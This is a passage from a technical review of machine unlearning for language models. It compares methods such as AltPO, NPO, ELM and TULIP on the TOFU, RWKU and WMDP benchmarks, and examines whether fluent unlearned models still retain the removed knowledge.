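| Method | TOFU forgetting | TOFU variety | TOFU win rate | RWKU forgetting | RWKU variety | RWKU win rate |
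|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 546 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 529 | 50.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 39.7 | 545 | 48.0 | 81.9 | 514 | 43.0 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 551 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 543 | 33.5 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 236 | 11.0 | 85.4 | 523 | 46.5 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 558 | 58.0 | 81.4 | 519 | 46.0 |

On TOFU, JensUn caused the most forgetting, but the resulting model repeated itself heavily and lost most comparisons with the original, even on instructions unrelated to the forgotten authors. MMLU accuracy barely reflected this damage, falling from 66.6% to 65.3%. On RWKU, JensUn left the model's general writing nearly intact.

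The repeated target might explain the collapse. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so JensUn trains the model to repeat "No idea" many times, whereas the answers about the Cod Wars and similar subjects were only a few words long. But RWKU's forget texts are whole paragraphs and caused no such damage, so length can't be the only cause. The settings might also have contributed. Yüce and colleagues chose them for TOFU using a measure of how easily the model completes the exact answers in each set, which doesn't account for fluency, and they ran each final test once. Their result shows that a bounded loss can still ruin a model's writing, but not that JensUn usually does.

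ATWU specifies no reply, so it fits the fourth position better. Like PALU, it starts from the observation that only some words in a forget-set answer carry the fact, but it needs no other model to mark them. Yüce and colleagues reason that a model should be able to keep its retain loss low while forgetting a name, but not while forgetting "the". They add a small scorer that uses the model's activations to give each token a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between updating the model and the scorer, and both updates rely on the conflict between the forget and retain losses. In an answer about an invented author's parents, the scorer learned to put most of the weight on the words for their professions.

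The forget loss multiplies each token's weight by a bounded version of gradient ascent. In its simplest form, for a token with probability p, that version is

$$\ell(p) = p^{\beta}\log p$$

The loss reaches its minimum of $-1/(e\beta)$ when $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. With β = 0.2, for example, training stops lowering the token's probability once it reaches about 0.7%. ATWU also lost less retained knowledge than JensUn, with losses of 3.5% against 9.6% on TOFU and 22.7% against 36.1% on RWKU.

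Yüce and colleagues tested whether choosing the right tokens is enough by replacing the scorer with ready-made labels for the telling words in TOFU. They scored a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by its percentage of forgetting minus the percentage loss of knowledge it was meant to keep. Plain gradient ascent on the labeled words scored 39.5, slightly below the 41.5 for the bounded loss applied to every word. The bounded loss on the labeled words scored 86.2, and ATWU, which identifies the words without these labels, scored 78.1.

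## How fluent the answers are in side-by-side tests

Most papers on these objectives used different models, forget sets and measures of fluency, so their scores aren't on the same scale. For example, ReLearn's rating of 4.94 out of 5 from GPT-4o can't be compared with ELM's reverse perplexity of 10.9. A few studies have tested several objectives on the same model and data and scored the replies to forget prompts directly.

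### AltPO and four other methods on TOFU

Mekala and colleagues compared AltPO with four other methods on Llama2-7b-chat, averaging each method's results over three random seeds. They scored the replies to forget prompts with Forget Utility, a metric in which GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0 or 1.

The judge must reason before scoring and consider each reply separately. In one example, the question is how the professions of a woman's sisters affected her volleyball skills. A reply about her interest in dancing scores 0 because it doesn't answer the question. A reply that changes the name "Mohit Khasran" to "Mohit Khasranav" also scores 0, while "I don't know about that" scores 1.

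The table gives the share of replies that scored 1 after the model was trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. It also gives forget quality (above 0.05 is a pass) and model utility for the 10% set. All the methods except plain gradient ascent included ordinary training on the retain data.

| Method | Sensible replies, 1% | Sensible replies, 5% | Sensible replies, 10% | Forget quality, 10% | Model utility, 10% |
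|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Refusal DPO | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

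On the largest set, the two methods that specify a reply and also make the original answer less likely did best among those that passed the forgetting test. Gradient ascent with retain training, often called gradient difference, preserved model utility, but only 1% of the model's replies to forget prompts made sense.

Plain gradient ascent is an apparent exception, with 97% sensible replies at 10%, but it failed the forgetting test by a wide margin and lost almost half of the model's utility. At 5%, only 16% of its replies made sense, and when Mekala and colleagues repeated the 10% test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, none did. The 97% result probably reflects mild training settings. The researchers chose each method's settings by weighing forget quality against model utility, and neither score depends on what the model writes about the forgotten authors.

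Refusal DPO beat AltPO on the 1% set, with a perfect score in all three runs. That test had only 40 questions, and AltPO's score had a spread of ±0.20 across runs, so the gap is not reliable. Refusal DPO also lowered model utility to 0.52 on that set, while AltPO left it at 0.62. On the two larger sets, about a third of refusal DPO's replies failed.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the order at 10% was the same, with AltPO at 0.86, refusal DPO at 0.63, NPO at 0.26 and gradient ascent with retain training at 0.01.

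### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

A reply can make sense and still differ from what a retrained model would have written. Mekala and colleagues therefore added a second measure, cleanness indistinguishability. A small public classifier, built on DistilBERT, gives each reply a probability of not being gibberish. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's scores with those of the retrained model. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

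$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(s) - F_{\text{retrained}}(s) \right|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of a model's replies that score $s$ or less. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. A value near zero means the two sets of scores differ enough to distinguish the models.

| Method | Average classifier score, 10% | p-value, 1% | p-value, 5% | p-value, 10% |
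|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.052 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.94 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 0.003 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.16 | 5.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Refusal DPO | 0.68 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| AltPO | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

AltPO was the only method that passed on all three sets. However, a model can fail the test without writing gibberish. The original model writes normal English about every author, but it failed on the 10% set. Its average score was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the retrained model. With 400 replies from each model, a gap D of about 0.10 is enough to bring the p-value below 0.05. With 40 replies, the gap must be about 0.30.

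Refusal DPO failed even at 1%, although the judge accepted all its replies and its average classifier score of 0.95 was as high as AltPO's. Short stock refusals probably receive very similar scores, while a retrained model's varied answers receive a wider range. At 1%, the classifier could not separate NPO from the retrained model, but the judge rejected a third of NPO's replies, most likely for altered names or answers that missed the question.

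AltPO succeeded on the first model but not on the second, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its p-value there at 10% was 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, although the judge still accepted 86% of its replies. NPO and refusal DPO failed by far more, with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁸.

### Detecting unlearning from ordinary replies

Differences in fluency can reveal a deletion even if nobody recovers the deleted fact. Suppose someone asks a model about a thousand little-known people and gets normal answers, true or false, for all but twelve. Those twelve probably asked for deletion, or the developer removed them for some other reason.

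Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this risk on 258 models unlearned with four methods. They adapted membership inference, which tests whether an example was in a model's training data, to test whether an example was in the forget set. Their attacks identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. The attacks use the model's loss and gradients on each example, so they need more access than a chat window gives.

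A model's replies alone can be enough to show that it has undergone unlearning, even when the questions are unrelated to the removed subject. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones. They report accuracy above 90% on unrelated prompts, and found unlearning easier to detect in larger models.

Chen and colleagues tested RMU and NPO, using WMDP questions as forget prompts and MMLU questions as unrelated ones. They gave a trained classifier either the text of the replies or the activations from which the model computes its logits. They also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of Yi-34B's replies. RMU visibly shifted the perplexity scores on WMDP questions. The change was much subtler on unrelated questions, but the classifier could still detect it.

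How easily unlearning can be detected from a model's answers alone depends on the method and the model. PaperNotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* gives 96% accuracy for detecting RMU in Yi-34B from its answers to MMLU questions, but only 54% in Zephyr-7B, where guessing would score 50%. For NPO on Zephyr-7B, accuracy was 99% to 100%. RMU was still easy to detect from Zephyr-7B's activations, but outsiders can read those only if the developer publishes the weights or otherwise exposes the activations.

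An attacker also needs suitable training examples. According to PaperNotes, a classifier trained on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to both kinds of question detected RMU with 79% accuracy on MMLU, but its accuracy was 52% when it was trained only on replies to forget prompts. An attacker who has not seen both the original and unlearned versions of a model would have to train the classifier on other models, and it might not transfer.

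Detection by a trained classifier is a much harder test than the one AltPO passed, because the classifier can use a reply's vocabulary, length and style, while cleanness indistinguishability reduces each reply to one number. Chen and colleagues did not test AltPO, refusal training or ELM, so nobody knows whether a readable target makes unlearning harder for a classifier to detect. Refusals and ELM's abrupt changes of topic would presumably be easy to spot on forget prompts.

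### A shared benchmark with eight methods

Two of AltPO's developers later helped build *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common software framework for unlearning experiments. The team used it to compare eight methods for making Llama-3.2-1B forget 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. They gave each method 27 tuning trials and used the same gibberish classifier, now called "forget fluency".

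They did not report fluency separately. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility M and the fluency score F, both relative to the original model and at most 1:

$$U = \frac{2MF}{M+F}$$

Since M cannot exceed 1, F must be at least $U/(2-U)$. The table includes this lower limit, calculated from the published scores. The forgetting score combines four measures of how much of the original answers the model retains, and a higher score means it retains less. The privacy score measures how closely the model's results under four membership inference attacks match those of a retrained model. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model and adjusts for answer length.

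| Method | Forgetting | Utility with fluency | Fluency is at least | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Refusal DPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Refusal relabeling | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
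| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.003 |

In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, AltPO, refusal DPO and NPO forgot by similar amounts, and the classifier flagged little gibberish from any of them. NPO had done much worse in the AltPO paper, where its average classifier score on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.41, against 0.92 for the original model. The two comparisons used models of different sizes, but the difference in tuning may matter more. Dorna and colleagues selected settings using a score that included fluency, while the AltPO paper used settings selected without regard to it. Some of NPO's reputation for gibberish may therefore come from how it was tuned.

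The classifier is also more lenient than the judge because it isn't given the question, so a grammatical reply about the wrong person can score well.

AltPO's success at cleanness indistinguishability shows only that its text resembled a retrained model's on Llama 2. On this smaller model, its privacy score was 0.06, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to the forgotten answers differed greatly from a retrained model's. When the overall ranking includes privacy along with forgetting and utility, SimNPO comes first and gradient ascent with retain training comes last. Without privacy, gradient ascent with retain training comes first, AltPO second and SimNPO sixth.

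### Gibberish scores on newer models

A 2026 comparison reports the classifier's score in a column of its own. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, wanted to test their own method, GUARD-IT, which leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs. A separate text encoder checks whether a question resembles the forget set. If it does, the program changes the activation h at a layer about a quarter of the way through the network:

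$$h' = (h - \alpha\hat{v})\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha\hat{v}\|}$$

The vector $\hat{v}$ points toward the forgotten content, minus the part shared with retained content, and α sets the strength. The fraction restores the activation's original length, so only its direction changes. Like NPO, GUARD-IT does not specify what the model should reply.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after it was trained to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, averaged over five seeds. The Combined score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting and model utility scores, and does not include fluency. SatImp and weighted gradient ascent change how much each token counts in the forget loss.

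| Method | Forgetting | Combined | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Retrained model | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SatImp | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
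| RMU | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The model with the highest combined score writes almost nothing but gibberish about the forgotten authors. The DPO model writes the most fluent text, but its model utility is only 0.25, compared with 0.64 for the retrained model. If DPO was trained to prefer refusals, as in OpenUnlearning, the model had probably started refusing questions about everyone.

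NPO, UNDIAL, SatImp and GUARD-IT produced similar amounts of forgetting (0.52 to 0.60), but their classifier scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. NPO scored best of the four, though its utility was slightly lower than GUARD-IT's (0.61 against 0.64). This again suggests that a model can still write grammatical text after well-tuned NPO.

Fluency also varied with model size and the number of unlearning requests. Weighted gradient ascent scored 0.71 and 0.73 on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but 0.18 on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NPO scored 0.94 after unlearning all the authors in the forget set at once. When Turani and colleagues split the same set into ten requests and unlearned them in turn, NPO's score fell to 0.05 by the sixth. GUARD-IT stayed at 0.83 throughout, because each request updates a stored set of vectors and leaves the model unchanged.

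Turani and colleagues also tested a version of GUARD-IT that separates refusal from forgetting. It keeps the check on the question but replaces the change in activations with an instruction to refuse. Its classifier scores were 0.87 to 0.92 across the three model sizes, usually higher than GUARD-IT's. But forgetting reached only 0.11 to 0.15, because the instruction barely lowered the probability of the original answers.

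### No test covers all four approaches at equal strength

A comparison of fluency is fair only if the methods produce similar amounts of forgetting. In GUARD-IT, changing the strength, α, can by itself make a large difference to that amount. On the 1-billion-parameter model, raising α increased forgetting at every layer tested. The chosen layer had a classifier score of 0.83 at α = 0.2. From α = 0.3 upward, scores fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 at each of the first 12 layers after the input, while utility on other subjects stayed at 0.60.

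OpenUnlearning comes closest to a fair test, since AltPO, refusal DPO and NPO represent three of the four approaches and reached similar forgetting scores. But it used one small model and a classifier that can't detect answers to the wrong question. The AltPO study used a stricter judge but did not match the methods on forgetting strength. Neither comparison included ELM. The ELM study measured reverse perplexity on WMDP, and the REDaCT study sorted replies into its own categories.

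In the missing experiment, researchers would tune a method from each approach to the same level of forgetting, then have people or a capable judge read the replies. They would need a forget set that suits both ELM, which removes a field of expertise, and the methods that train on questions and answers. TOFU doesn't suit ELM because its invented biographies contain no such field.

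## Whether fluent answers hide knowledge that remains

A model that answers fluently without mentioning a fact may still know it. In the AltPO experiments, a model trained on substitute answers alone learned new replies without losing the old ones. Kim, Shen and colleagues similarly suggest in *TULIP* that any method that works only on a model's output may change its answers without removing its knowledge.

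A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In behavioral suppression, the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts but may still hold it in its weights. In attenuation, the knowledge is weakened but remains in the model. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained without the forget set. The survey considers achieving this in large models an open problem. *Position* (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for training that aims to match a model retrained without the forget set, which would exclude teaching a model to say "I don't know."

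Defenders of objectives that keep answers fluent can reply that a model can stay fluent without losing the knowledge, or lose the knowledge without staying fluent. If they are right, neither a readable answer nor gibberish shows whether the knowledge remains.

### Retesting the Harry Potter model

"Who's Harry Potter" trained Llama 2 to predict generic words in place of those peculiar to the novels. The resulting model is a good test case because its answers were fluent from the start. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight evaluations on the released model. They confirmed a large effect on the original familiarity score, for which GPT-4 looks for details of the books in a model's completions, with the unlearned model scoring 77% lower than Llama 2.

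Some of this forgetting held up well. The unlearned model still scored below the original when the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, although the original also did poorly in those languages. Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its score, but not to the unlearned model's level, so the training did more than a simple instruction.

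Knowledge of the books returned in other tests. Prompts written to draw it out modestly raised the unlearned model's familiarity score, as did background text about the books. After further training on excerpts totaling about a tenth of the series, the model scored close to the original.

Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score made the method look more effective than it was. A model can get a high score only by writing words peculiar to the books, and the training had taught the unlearned model to avoid those words. They therefore used GPT-4 to build a set of 1,239 trivia questions. When the models had to choose between two options by writing only "A" or "B", the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original. On short written answers, which GPT-4 graded, it did better than the original. Lynch and colleagues point out that the training had targeted writing Harry Potter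 text, which is a different task from answering trivia.

They also looked for knowledge in the model's activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations at one layer. On easy questions, probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, probes were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model than on the original. The wrong options in the easy questions were less connected to the books, so a probe could do well by detecting which option sounded like Harry Potter. The hard questions are therefore better evidence, and most of the knowledge needed for them also seems to have survived.

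The training also weakened knowledge it was not meant to remove. Familiarity fell in four of five related domains, with significant losses on English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

### Equal fluency, unequal erasure

Gandikota and colleagues expanded the trivia questions from two options to four, so that guessing would score 25%, and gave them to several versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. If fluent answers always came with surviving knowledge, every fluent model should score about the same on these questions.

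| Version | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |

ELM and "Who's Harry Potter" had the same reverse perplexity, slightly lower than the original model's. But ELM removed about two-thirds of the original model's margin over random guessing, while "Who's Harry Potter" removed about a fifth. ELM also kept more of the model's general ability. RMU's result is less informative because Gandikota and colleagues say a more thorough search for settings might have improved it.

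This is good evidence that a model can stay fluent without keeping the knowledge, although models with equal R-PPL scores may not write equally sensible prose. Giving the fluency loss more weight did weaken ELM's forgetting on Llama-3-8B.

### Refusals that mask knowledge

Refusal training produces fluent replies but leaves the knowledge largely intact. Gu and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about hazardous biology, using answer preservation to protect its other answers. The model refused many open-ended questions, but its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions stayed high. They call this "masked knowledge". Ye, Zhang and Wu had earlier found a similar pattern with questions about famous people, where refusal training barely affected multiple-choice answers.

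When Gu and colleagues applied RMU before the same refusal training, the model also refused often, but its multiple-choice accuracy was low. A model that refuses may therefore still have the knowledge or lack it, depending on its other training, and a developer who sees only the refusals can't tell which.

### Where the lost probability goes

Knowledge can also survive in a model trained to make the original answer unlikely. Earlier, Xu and colleagues described a "probability seesaw", in which the next most likely token replaces a suppressed one. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in whole answers, with probability moving to close variants. They call this the squeezing effect.

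The effect follows from how gradient ascent changes the logits. If each logit could change independently, one training step would lower the unwanted token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and raise every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. For example, if the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.6, "Hermione" 0.3 and "the" 0.05 (invented numbers), a step against "Ron" raises the logit of "Hermione" six times as much as that of "the". The most likely alternatives gain the most, and in a trained model these are often other ways of saying the same thing.

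In one example from TOFU, the original model was asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in and answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both scores indicate successful forgetting, but the new reply was "She mainly writes in English," which still gives the fact.

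English is also an easy guess, so Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether the pattern was general. They sampled answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had a language model judge how close each was in meaning to the true answer. The most probable answers were the closest. The NPO model's replies were nearly as close, and much closer than a retrained model's. The probabilities recorded during training also fit the explanation. Gradient ascent and NPO both began by making the likely alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later destroyed these alternatives along with everything else, while NPO kept them.

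Their remedy is to train against the alternatives as well. In the version that works on single tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_t \sum_v w_{t,v}\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad w_t = (1-\kappa)\,e_{y_t} + \kappa\,q_t$$

Here $e_{y_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the original token and 0 elsewhere, and $q_t$ contains the model's current probabilities for its few most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. When κ = 0, the loss is ordinary gradient ascent. In the example above, with κ = 0.5 and only the top two tokens in $q_t$, the upward push on "Hermione" falls from 0.30 to about 0.13. A second version, BS-S, samples whole replies to which the model assigns high probability and adds them to the forget set.

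On WMDP, BS-S lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy to 26% and left its MMLU accuracy at 54%, while NPO left them at 27% and 44%. On TOFU, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged replies from models trained with either version of the method to be more natural and less similar to the original answers than the baselines' replies. More thorough forgetting therefore came with more fluent text, which is hard to explain if fluency depends on keeping the knowledge.

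### Asking the same question many times

Most tests of unlearning read one reply per question, usually the one built from the likeliest token at each step. Chat services normally sample their replies at random, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measured the worst of k replies:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

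On TOFU, $S_j$ is 1 if reply j implies the true answer and 0 otherwise, so leak@k is the chance that at least one of k replies implies it. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after unlearning 10% of the authors. The last column is the average share of replies about retained authors that implied the correct answer. PMC is Partial Model Collapse. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model's replies and adds any that leak the true answer to the forget set.

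| Method | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO's leakage rises from 21% with one reply to 75% with 128, but the retrained model, which never saw these authors, also reaches 62% with 128. With enough attempts, a model will guess many of the occupations and genres, and the automatic judge may accept some loose matches. The gap between NPO and the retrained model is therefore a better measure of what remains than NPO's leakage alone. NPO closed 69% of the gap between the original and retrained models when measured with one reply, but only 53% with 128, so repeated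 sampling does reveal some knowledge that a single reply hides.

RULE and PMC leak much less than the retrained model. A model with no information about an author would sometimes guess right, so such a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. RULE may have trained the model to avoid particular answers. PMC may have left the model's replies with so little variety that sampling 128 of them was hardly different from sampling one. The PMC model also lost more than a third of its correct answers about retained authors.

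Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, leakage on TOFU barely rose with more replies. A company can impose this restriction when it runs the model itself, but not once it has released the weights. The leakage score also doesn't measure fluency. On open-ended WMDP questions, an NPO model that wrote gibberish scored zero for leakage.

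### Separating a fact from the means of expressing it

The most direct evidence for separability comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues moved one activation from one model to another. The first model was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on all of TOFU, and the second was a retrained model, fine-tuned without 5% of the authors. They gave both models a question about an omitted author and the answer up to some word, then had them predict the next token. At one layer, they replaced the retrained model's activation at the last position with the first model's, then ran the retrained model's remaining layers.

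The retrained model on its own predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many of them follow from grammar or the question. With the transplanted activation, it predicted all of them. Its later layers had never learned these facts, so the missing information must have come from that single activation.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model answers in two stages: formation, in which the earlier layers work out the next token, and readout, in which the later layers turn the result into logits. The retrained model can perform readout for facts it never learned, so readout must be a general skill. Unlearning should therefore stop the answer from forming and leave the later layers intact.

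A transplant just before the output would almost always succeed, because the activation there already determines the next token. The informative result is therefore how early a transplant succeeds. Kim and colleagues defined the boundary as the earliest layer at which the transplant succeeds and keeps succeeding at every later layer, and found that it varied widely between tokens. Methods such as RMU and LUNAR, which work at one fixed layer, will therefore act too early for some tokens and too late for others.

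TULIP picks the layer separately for each token. Because a developer normally has no retrained model, it estimates the boundary by applying the model's output matrix to each layer's activation and finding the point from which the right token stays on top. The forget loss then acts at that layer, $\hat{\ell}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\cos^2\left(h_{\hat{\ell}}(x),\, w_t\right)\right]$$

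Here $h_{\hat{\ell}}(x)$ is the activation after the model's usual final normalization, and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix that produces the logit of the unwanted token t. The loss is zero when these two vectors are at right angles, so the activation no longer raises the token's logit. The loss's gradient doesn't reach the layers above $\hat{\ell}$. A retain loss penalizes changes to the activations on other text.

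When asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, the original model gave Hina Ameen. The retrained model and the TULIP model answered with the same wrong name, Anaya Jehangir, in complete sentences. The NPO model answered "HinaAmeen".

Leaving the later layers unchanged also helped other methods. When Kim and colleagues applied existing forget losses at TULIP's layers, utility on TOFU rose from 0.80 to 0.94 for gradient ascent with retain training and from 0.86 to 0.95 for NPO, compared with 0.94 for the retrained model. Their utility measure covers only retained and general subjects, so the evidence that readout also keeps replies to forget prompts fluent comes from the transplant and from samples.

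The transplant shows that a fact and the means of expressing it can come from different parts of a network, but not that TULIP removes the fact. The loss clears one direction in the activation, and the information might survive in others. TULIP's forget quality held up when the researchers reworded the questions, but fell from 0.89 to 0.30 when they stored the weights with only 4 bits each. They suspect that the change to the model was too narrow to survive the rounding.

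### Looking for what is left inside

ELM's probe results better support the view that unlearning removes knowledge rather than hiding it. Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Zephyr-7B to answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions. After ELM or RMU, the probes scored close to chance throughout the network on both biology and cybersecurity. They scored higher after RepNoise, particularly on cybersecurity.

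A linear probe can miss information, however. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its activations still contain. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation R by a matrix W to obtain the logits. Suppose that some direction v in the activation affects all the logits equally:

$$W(R + a\,v) = WR + a\lambda\,\mathbf{1}$$

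Here λ is a constant and **1** is a list of ones. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fact stored along v has no effect on the output. The proof shows that this is possible, and the researchers then tested whether it happens in trained models.

In one experiment, a small decoder learned to write answers from the activations at each layer, rather than choose among options as a probe does. It was trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the remaining 20%. One question about a news article asked in which year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama 2 model unlearned with NPO answered fluently but wrongly that it was 2004, while the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end.

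On TOFU, news articles and WMDP, the decoders often recovered more than the models' own answers revealed. RMU did worse on this test than its linear probes had suggested. On WMDP, models trained with gradient ascent with retain training, NPO or its variant SimNPO leaked almost nothing in their replies, but decoders still recovered substantial content. Objectives that don't specify a fluent reply can therefore leave hidden knowledge too.

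*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers a possible mechanism, arguing that widely used unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", whose negative influence hides the answer while the knowledge remains. If unlearning erased the fact, the neurons that promote the answer should contribute less to it.

These findings weaken the case for ELM but don't refute it. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test ELM, and their decoder could have learned some facts from its own training questions instead of recovering them from the model. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a detail from a training question might help with a test question about the same person. They also list no retrained model for this experiment, so we can't see how well a decoder does when there is nothing to recover.

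Further training is another way to look for remaining knowledge, on the theory that a model relearns knowledge faster if it was only suppressed. Gandikota and colleagues trained the ELM model on its original forget set. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, and the further training raised it to 42.2%. Cybersecurity accuracy had fallen from 44.3% to 27.2% and rose to 29.4%. The model regained about a third of the lost biology accuracy and an eighth of the lost cybersecurity accuracy.

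Most of the knowledge did not return, which suggests that unlearning changed more than how the model answers. But the forget set contains biology material, so even a model that had never seen it would learn something from this training. We therefore can't tell how much of the 12.5-point gain was recovered knowledge and how much was new learning.

### What evidence would decide the question

Researchers still need to compare fluent unlearned models with a retrained model on tests that don't depend on how the models phrase their replies. They would first match several unlearned models for fluency, including at least one trained on substitutes, one on refusals and one on a target like ELM's. They would then test these models and the retrained model with the same multiple-choice questions, repeated sampling and decoders. The decoders should be tested on questions about people who were not in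 the decoders' training data. For the relearning test, the new text should be related to the forgotten subject but omit the facts in the questions, so that any advantage over the retrained model comes from knowledge already in the weights.

If every fluent model recovered the facts more easily than the retrained model, it would mean that current methods for keeping answers fluent leave some of the knowledge in the model. A single fluent model that matched the retrained one on all the tests would show that a model can lose the knowledge and still answer fluently.

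This comparison takes little compute with TOFU, but TOFU's facts come from a brief round of fine-tuning and may be easier to remove than knowledge a model learned from thousands of documents. To test ELM on the broad subjects it was designed for, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on data that excludes all text about one harmless field, though a small model would be enough.

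## Plausible substitute or admitted ignorance: which is the right answer

Suppose a model has completely lost a fact about a person but can still write good English. When a user asks about the fact, the model could invent an answer or reply that it doesn't have the information. Some researchers compare the reply with what a model retrained without the forget set would have written, while others judge it by whether it accurately tells the user what information the model has.

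### The retrained model as the standard

Mekala and colleagues want a model to give sensible replies about people it has never encountered, "even if those responses are hallucinated". By this standard, the professions that AltPO invents are acceptable. But they leave open whether a model should say "I don't know" or behave like a retrained one, and suggest that developers adjust the replies in a later step.

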